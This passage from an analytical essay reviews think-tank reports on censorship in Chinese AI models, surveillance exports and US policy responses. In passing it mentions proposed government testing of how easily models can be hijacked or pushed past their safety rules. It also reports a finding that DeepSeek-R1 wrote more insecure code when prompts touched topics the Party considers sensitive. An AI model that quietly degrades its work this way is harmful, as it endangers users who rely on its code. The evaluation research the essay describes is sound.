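| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | about 25 percent |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B | about 14 percent |

Remler concludes that Chinese models follow the Party more closely with each new version. The jump between the two DeepSeek models fits this conclusion, but it reflects only one company's update, and Alibaba's model, released later, scored well below DeepSeek's. In English, the original DeepSeek-R1 repeated fewer talking points than the American models. The tests show that the Party's line is present in the models' trained parameters, and that how much of it they repeat depends on the model and the language.

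Ryan and colleagues collected 160 images on 12 sensitive subjects, including the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, Taiwan and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong, and added some control images that Chinese censors should have had no reason to block. They asked each model to describe each image in a few sentences and explain its likely context or significance. They made the request in English, in the simplified characters of mainland China and in the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong, and ran each test three times. The Chinese models were Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, Baidu's Ernie 4.5 VL, Zhipu's GLM 4.5V and DeepSeek VL2, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison.

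How often a model refused depended heavily on whose servers it ran on. On Alibaba's international cloud service, Qwen answered fewer than 30 percent of the requests about sensitive images. On an American company's servers, it answered 98 percent in English, 80 percent in simplified Chinese and 65 percent in traditional Chinese. GLM answered no requests about Uyghur protests on its maker's service and almost all of them on an American one. Much of the refusal therefore comes from a filter that the Chinese company adds, which is not included when someone downloads the model. Ernie and DeepSeek answered nearly every request.

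Even when a model answers, its answer can mislead. In responses to a picture of Tiananmen, the Chinese models tended to avoid words such as "crackdown," "reform" and even "Beijing." Ernie's English answer about a photograph of a Falun Gong protest in London mentioned the Chinese government's persecution of the group, but its answer in simplified Chinese told the user to "consciously resist the infiltration of cults." Qwen's English answer about a march in support of the Dalai Lama described the Tibetan struggle for autonomy, while its answer in traditional Chinese was mainly about the inviolability of China's territory. These answers came from models on American servers, so downloading a model doesn't remove the slant.

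The study may overstate what an ordinary user would see, because Ryan and colleagues told each model its name and developer, which they acknowledge encouraged answers reflecting Chinese rules. The American models also withheld some answers about pictures. GPT-5 would not identify Hu Jintao, China's former president, in a photograph, probably because of OpenAI's privacy policy, while GLM did. But a privacy policy doesn't explain why a model would call Falun Gong a cult in one language and a persecuted group in another.

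Both sets of tests measured the models' answers but not their effect on what readers believe. Someone in Shanghai who gets no answer about Tiananmen may already know what happened, may look elsewhere, or may take the refusal as a sign that there is something to hide. Chinese censors were also keeping the massacre off the internet long before chatbots existed, so a censored chatbot may do little to make people there less informed. It could matter more in a country where people would otherwise have found an honest account. Ryan and colleagues think constant filtering makes the Party's view of the world seem normal even to cynical users. That is plausible, but testing it would require randomly assigning people to censored or uncensored models and asking them some weeks later what they thought. Drexel and Withers offered no such evidence for their forecast either. One of their examples, a fake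 video of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender, did not stop Ukrainians from fighting.

### The trouble with chatbots for an autocrat

Generative AI may also create problems for autocrats. An editor can approve a newspaper before it is printed, but no official can read all of a chatbot's answers in advance because it writes a new one every time. According to Ryan and colleagues, Chinese engineers told the news site Initium Media that censoring a model was like playing Whac-a-Mole because users keep finding new euphemisms. Baidu's chatbot ended a conversation when a user asked it to draw a yellow bear in a red shirt, a joke about Xi. Blocking such jokes requires someone at the company to keep up with them. The same researchers reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and found that companies still need people for cultural and political judgment.

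Censorship can also make a model less useful. Under China's national standard for generative AI, models must refuse at least 95 percent of forbidden questions but fewer than 5 percent of permitted ones. The standard doesn't specify how models should treat uploaded pictures, and on Alibaba's service Qwen refused 15 percent of requests about a control group made up mainly of foreign protests, such as Black Lives Matter marches. Political training may also make a model worse at other tasks. Remler cites the security company CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned subjects the Party considers sensitive. Remler treats this as a danger to foreign users, but Chinese programmers also use DeepSeek.

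Remler has a good answer to the claim that the Party can't control its models. Companies must register public AI products and pass a security assessment before release, and CAISI found the Party's line in the models' output even when they ran outside China. Imperfect control can also be useful. Chinese internet censorship has always had gaps, but it works because most people don't look for them.

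He has less to offer on an autocrat's need to know what people really think. Software that searches posts for discontent can detect only what people dare to write. If fear and censorship have already removed the complaints, everyone will appear content. Remler calls censorship and surveillance "operationally inseparable" because the same tools do both jobs, but the two can also conflict, because the more thoroughly the Party silences people, the less it can learn from what they say. Reading private messages would help only until people became careful there too.

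## What CNAS proposed and what the United States did

CNAS analysts have proposed responses since 2019. The United States has adopted many of the measures aimed at Chinese companies, but few of those that would set rules for American companies or help other countries buy alternatives to Chinese technology. In 2021, Cirillo and colleagues judged American efforts insufficient and expected sanctions and export controls to become less effective as China and Russia found ways around them.

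### Rules at home

Scharre told the US-China commission in 2023 that "our work begins at home," in testimony published by CNAS. He asked Congress for a national privacy law, as Cirillo and colleagues had done, because American companies collect huge amounts of personal data under a patchwork of state and local rules.

In 2022, a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. A successor bill failed in June 2024 when the same committee canceled its scheduled vote. Congress did pass a narrow law that year that bars data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China and a few other adversaries, but it leaves American companies free to collect that data. Even the 2022 bill would not have restricted police use of face recognition, because it covered companies and not government agencies.

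Scharre also wanted companies to tell users when AI had generated a text, voice, image or video. California passed a disclosure law in 2024, but Congress has not set a general rule. China has had one since September 2025, which requires visible labels and hidden data identifying the company that supplied the content. The hidden data could help the authorities trace banned jokes as well as fake videos, so disclosure rules, though useful, don't make a country's AI policy democratic.

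His request for a law on foreign ownership was more successful. In April 2024 Congress ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or see it banned, and let the president make the same demand of other apps controlled by foreign adversaries. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and in January 2026 ByteDance handed the American business to a joint venture in which it kept just under 20 percent. One of the three lead investors is MGX, a state-backed fund from the United Arab Emirates. Cirillo and colleagues name the Emirates among the U.S. partners that censor media platforms.

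### Costs for repression

CNAS's *Democracy by Design* (2020), by Kara Frederick, has a section on penalizing human rights abuses that rely on technology. To penalize such abuses, Cirillo and colleagues recommended more use of Magnitsky sanctions, which freeze the American assets of foreigners involved in abuses, and of the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations to which exports need a license. They also suggested a separate sanctions list for companies that sell mass surveillance systems without safeguards.

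The Commerce Department had already set a precedent in October 2019, when it listed 28 Chinese organizations over Xinjiang. Twenty were police or other government bodies, and the other eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face recognition company SenseTime. The department added CloudWalk, the company in the Zimbabwe deal, in 2020. In December 2021, a month after Cirillo and colleagues published their report, the Treasury barred Americans from investing in SenseTime and then in eight more Chinese technology companies, including CloudWalk. Congress also passed a law that month blocking imports from Xinjiang unless the importer can show they were made without forced labor.

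The companies survived the restrictions. Hikvision reported revenue of about 58 billion yuan in 2019 and about 92 billion in 2024. SenseTime briefly postponed its share sale in Hong Kong and then raised around $740 million. Both might have grown faster without the restrictions, but Chinese police departments evidently kept buying. There is some sign that the restrictions affected Hikvision, which also wants customers abroad. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2024 that it had withdrawn from contracts with local governments in Xinjiang, though withdrawing does not remove the cameras it had already installed.

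Congress also acted on a less noticed proposal from Cirillo and colleagues to stop former American intelligence staff from selling their skills to foreign governments. A 2022 law made them wait 30 months before doing such work.

Cirillo and colleagues were more cautious about chips. They saw that Chinese AI companies depended on American graphics processors, but warned that cutting off the supply could encourage China to make its own. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips in October 2022, mainly on military grounds, though it also mentioned human rights abuses. Remler reports that the controls have hurt Chinese developers. Alibaba and DeepSeek have both acknowledged damage from chip shortages, and Tang Jie, a cofounder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, said in early 2026 that the gap with American models may be widening. But Zhipu's GLM-5 model is compatible with Huawei's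 chips, the kind of substitution that Cirillo and colleagues feared.

This evidence is about large language models. Matching a face against a database takes far less computing power, so the controls probably do little to limit the recognition systems already running in Chinese cities. The controls could matter more for newer police systems that use language models to read reports and describe video. Washington has also loosened the controls. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds.

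Remler wrongly complains that no Chinese AI developer has faced American "sanctions of any kind since 2024." The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, a date Remler gives elsewhere in the report, although his conclusion puts the listing in 2024. In March 2025 the department also listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that builds large models. The Pentagon named Tencent a "Chinese military company" in January 2025 and Alibaba in June 2026, according to Frontado's *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (2026). That label mainly restricts Pentagon contracts, so it may not count as a sanction, but both companies are among the seven developers Remler examines.

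His broader complaint about inaction has more support. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026) dates the panel's decision to 2025 and quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman urging Washington to stop politicizing trade. Listing DeepSeek would restrict what Americans could send to the company, but it would not stop anyone from downloading its models.

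The United States used the Entity List in 2019 to punish companies for helping the police in Xinjiang, and has since used it to protect the American lead in computing power. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department listed a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to Megaspeed. Officials suspected them of diverting advanced AI chips to China.

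### Alternatives abroad

Scharre and the 2021 report both proposed a formal group of technology-leading democracies, sometimes called the "Tech 10," to coordinate standards and export controls. It would have included the G7 countries and others such as India, Israel and South Korea. The Biden administration came closest to this in 2023, when it and more than 20 other governments endorsed a voluntary code of conduct on keeping surveillance tools from governments that would abuse them. The Trade and Technology Council, through which the United States and the European Union were supposed to work on such questions, last met in April 2024.

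In December 2025 the Trump administration launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for AI. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined within weeks. Their membership makes sense for a group concerned with chips, energy and investment, but a group that includes them could hardly write democratic rules for surveillance. Remler wants a smaller group, in which nine allies would meet with the United States every month to share test results and plan joint action against Chinese developers. He suggests dissolving it if it achieves nothing measurable in a year.

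Technical standards are a less visible part of the same contest. Scharre cites leaked papers from 2019 in which delegates to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, considered rules for face recognition that included storing a person's race. A manufacturer following such a standard would build that field into its product, so any police force that bought it could sort people by ethnicity without asking for a special version. Scharre wanted more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to take part in these negotiations. Cirillo and colleagues proposed grants for small American companies that can't afford to attend. The United States won an important vote in 2022, when the ITU's members chose an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, over a Russian to lead it. But in 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting NIST's budget by about $325 million.

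Finance is the oldest of these ideas. CNAS's *Why the United States Needs a Digital Development Fund* (2019) proposed lines of credit for American companies, and a few foreign ones, competing with state-backed Chinese companies. Cirillo and colleagues wanted to set up the fund through the US Agency for International Development (USAID), working with the government's Development Finance Corporation. The case for it is good because cheap credit directly addresses the cost problem that Chilukuri and Scanlon found in Kenya.

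The United States never created the fund, and the Trump administration closed USAID in July 2025. Cirillo and colleagues wanted the State Department's Global Engagement Center to work with local journalists against disinformation, but the center closed in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew it. Congress did expand the Development Finance Corporation. In December 2025 it raised the limit on the corporation's total commitments from $60 billion to $205 billion, though the corporation doesn't have to use the increase for digital projects. The Atlantic Council's *Financing the Future of Connectivity* (2026) still lists reform of the corporation among its five main recommendations.

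The administration's own answer is the American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025. It promotes packages of American chips, data centers, models and applications, and the government helps finance them. Remler thinks the program can reduce other countries' dependence on China but finds it disconnected from the rest of the problem, including surveillance.

Cirillo and colleagues had already written that replacing Chinese investment may make sense in a democracy such as Israel, but that Saudi Arabia would use the technology for the same authoritarian ends wherever it came from. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Such sales may keep Huawei out and earn American companies a lot of money, but they don't make Saudi dissidents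 safer.

### Paying for democratic technology

In a 2025 CNAS report, Drexel observes that the Chinese government is by far the biggest customer for authoritarian technology. Companies that build better systems for tracking people therefore have a known buyer, and no customer of that size exists for tools that make government more open. Drexel proposes that the United States and like-minded countries create an innovation fund equal to 15 percent of China's estimated annual purchases of authoritarian technology.

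Suppose, for illustration, that China spends $20 billion a year on authoritarian technology. The fund would receive 15% of that, or $3 billion, shared among the participating countries. The size of the fund depends heavily on what counts as authoritarian technology. If analysts decided that half of the $20 billion went to ordinary traffic cameras, the fund would shrink to $1.5 billion, although the democracies would still need the same tools.

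Some of those tools are fairly well understood. Cirillo and colleagues recommended research into differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out one person's record from them, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data it can't read. A transit agency could use such methods to count passengers without keeping a file on each one. The United States has not set up the research fund, which would supply only part of what China's procurement provides. Chinese police buy finished products in bulk, year after year, and a company in a democracy would still need a city willing to do that after its grant ran out.

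### Testing Chinese models

Remler's main proposal is for the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment of every major Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. The department's AI testing office, CAISI, would do the testing and repeat its political questions for each model. At a minimum, CAISI would also test how easily an outsider can hijack a model acting on a user's behalf, and how easily a user can get it to break its safety rules. Other agencies would get any classified findings within 96 hours. Remler estimates the cost at $10 million to $20 million a year.

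By June 2026 the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months after the model came out. Speed matters because organizations adopt new models quickly. More than 20 of China's large state-owned companies began integrating DeepSeek-R1 within weeks of its release, and a foreign company that has built its software around a model will be reluctant to replace it because of a warning published months later.

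Three days is enough to run a prepared set of questions and attacks, but probably not to find out how dangerous a model could be if someone spent months adapting it. A quick report that found little could therefore be falsely reassuring. The assessments would also come from the department that runs the AI exports program, so foreign officials might reasonably wonder whether a warning about a Chinese model was meant to sell an American one. Publishing the questions and full answers would help address that doubt by letting others repeat the tests.

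The assessments would mostly protect users outside China. People in China already live with the censorship that CAISI measures, and the assessments wouldn't enable them to choose a different government.

### Whether to give models away

In The Hill in 2023, Drexel and Withers urged companies not to open-source the technical details of their leading models and asked the US government to restrict exports of the models themselves. They criticized Meta and the AI company Hugging Face for helping to make large language models freely available to everyone, including autocrats.

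In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose users were working on a tool for reporting anti-Chinese protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities. The tool appeared to run on Llama, Meta's open-weight model.

Chinese companies have since removed much of the reason for following the advice. In early 2026 the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a service popular with start-ups, were all Chinese, and Remler found them as much as 17 times cheaper than American competitors. A police ministry anywhere can download a capable Chinese model, so it loses nothing if an American company withholds one of similar quality.

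Withholding American models can even help Beijing. Alibaba's Qwen3 family includes 32 models, the smallest of which can run on a phone, while the smallest version of OpenAI's open-weight model is too large for one. A programmer in Nairobi who needs a free model for a phone is likely to choose Alibaba's and get any political slant it has. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American companies to release open-weight models, partly to make them the world's standard.

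Retraining may remove the slant. In February 2025, Perplexity, an American search company, released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Remler says that researchers need to study how much of the slant survives such retraining.

The 2023 advice still makes sense for the best models, because releasing a model's parameters on the day it is finished would wipe out the American lead. Keeping the parameters secret can only prolong that lead, because others can train their own models on an American model's answers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have reported that others have done this without permission, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are among those accused.

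### Speed, rules and a democratic agenda

By 2025 Drexel was putting more weight on speed. He wants the United States to extend its lead over China as far as possible and to promote American AI abroad while "focusing less on risks." Many developing countries, he argues, suspect that safety rules are meant to hold them back, and Beijing encourages the suspicion. He also considers China's safety culture poor, so he thinks spreading American AI may prevent more accidents than negotiating with Beijing would.

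Scharre puts more emphasis on rules. He accepts that a democracy makes them slowly, because companies, civil society groups and several levels of government all have a say, and he thinks this makes the rules better. He wants Congress to hurry, but he doesn't want officials to dictate the rules as the Chinese Communist Party can.

The two positions are compatible in principle but conflict in practice. Drexel's remark about risks is mostly about catastrophes, such as an AI system escaping human control, and a limit on police face recognition would not slow the training of a language model. But the Trump administration has cited competition with China as a reason to avoid regulation, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. States and cities have passed most of the American limits on face recognition,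 so Scharre's case for the democratic model depends on their freedom to pass them. Drexel writes that American technology companies abroad often accommodate authoritarian technology and sometimes actively support it. Helping those companies expand faster, without rules on what they may sell and to whom, would make that worse.

Divya Siddarth, who directs the Collective Intelligence Project and used to work at Microsoft, thinks the emphasis on competition is part of the problem. In *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (2023), her review of Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds*, she praises the book's research and its proposals on immigration. But she says it doesn't answer Scharre's own call for democracies to "advance a positive agenda for AI governance." She asks what democracies will do about the few companies that control the most advanced models, and about people whose work AI changes. Citizens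 have few ways to influence how their institutions use AI, and she thinks an arms race tends to narrow innovation to whatever the competition requires. Among other things, she suggests an international body to track AI's effects on society, modeled on the UN's climate panel.

Scharre's testimony, given two months before the review appeared, addresses some of this. He criticizes American "surveillance capitalism," asks for privacy and disclosure laws that would protect people whether or not China existed, and defends public participation in making those laws. He does not discuss jobs or the concentration of the industry, and the participation he describes is the ordinary legislative process, which has not yet produced the privacy law he wants.

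Drexel comes closer to conceding Siddarth's point. He writes in his report that the United States lacks a clear vision of how technology could strengthen democracy, and proposes a President's Council on Artificial Intelligence to develop one. The council and his proposed innovation fund would begin a positive agenda. But Siddarth wanted ordinary citizens to have a say in that agenda, and a presidential council would not by itself give them one.
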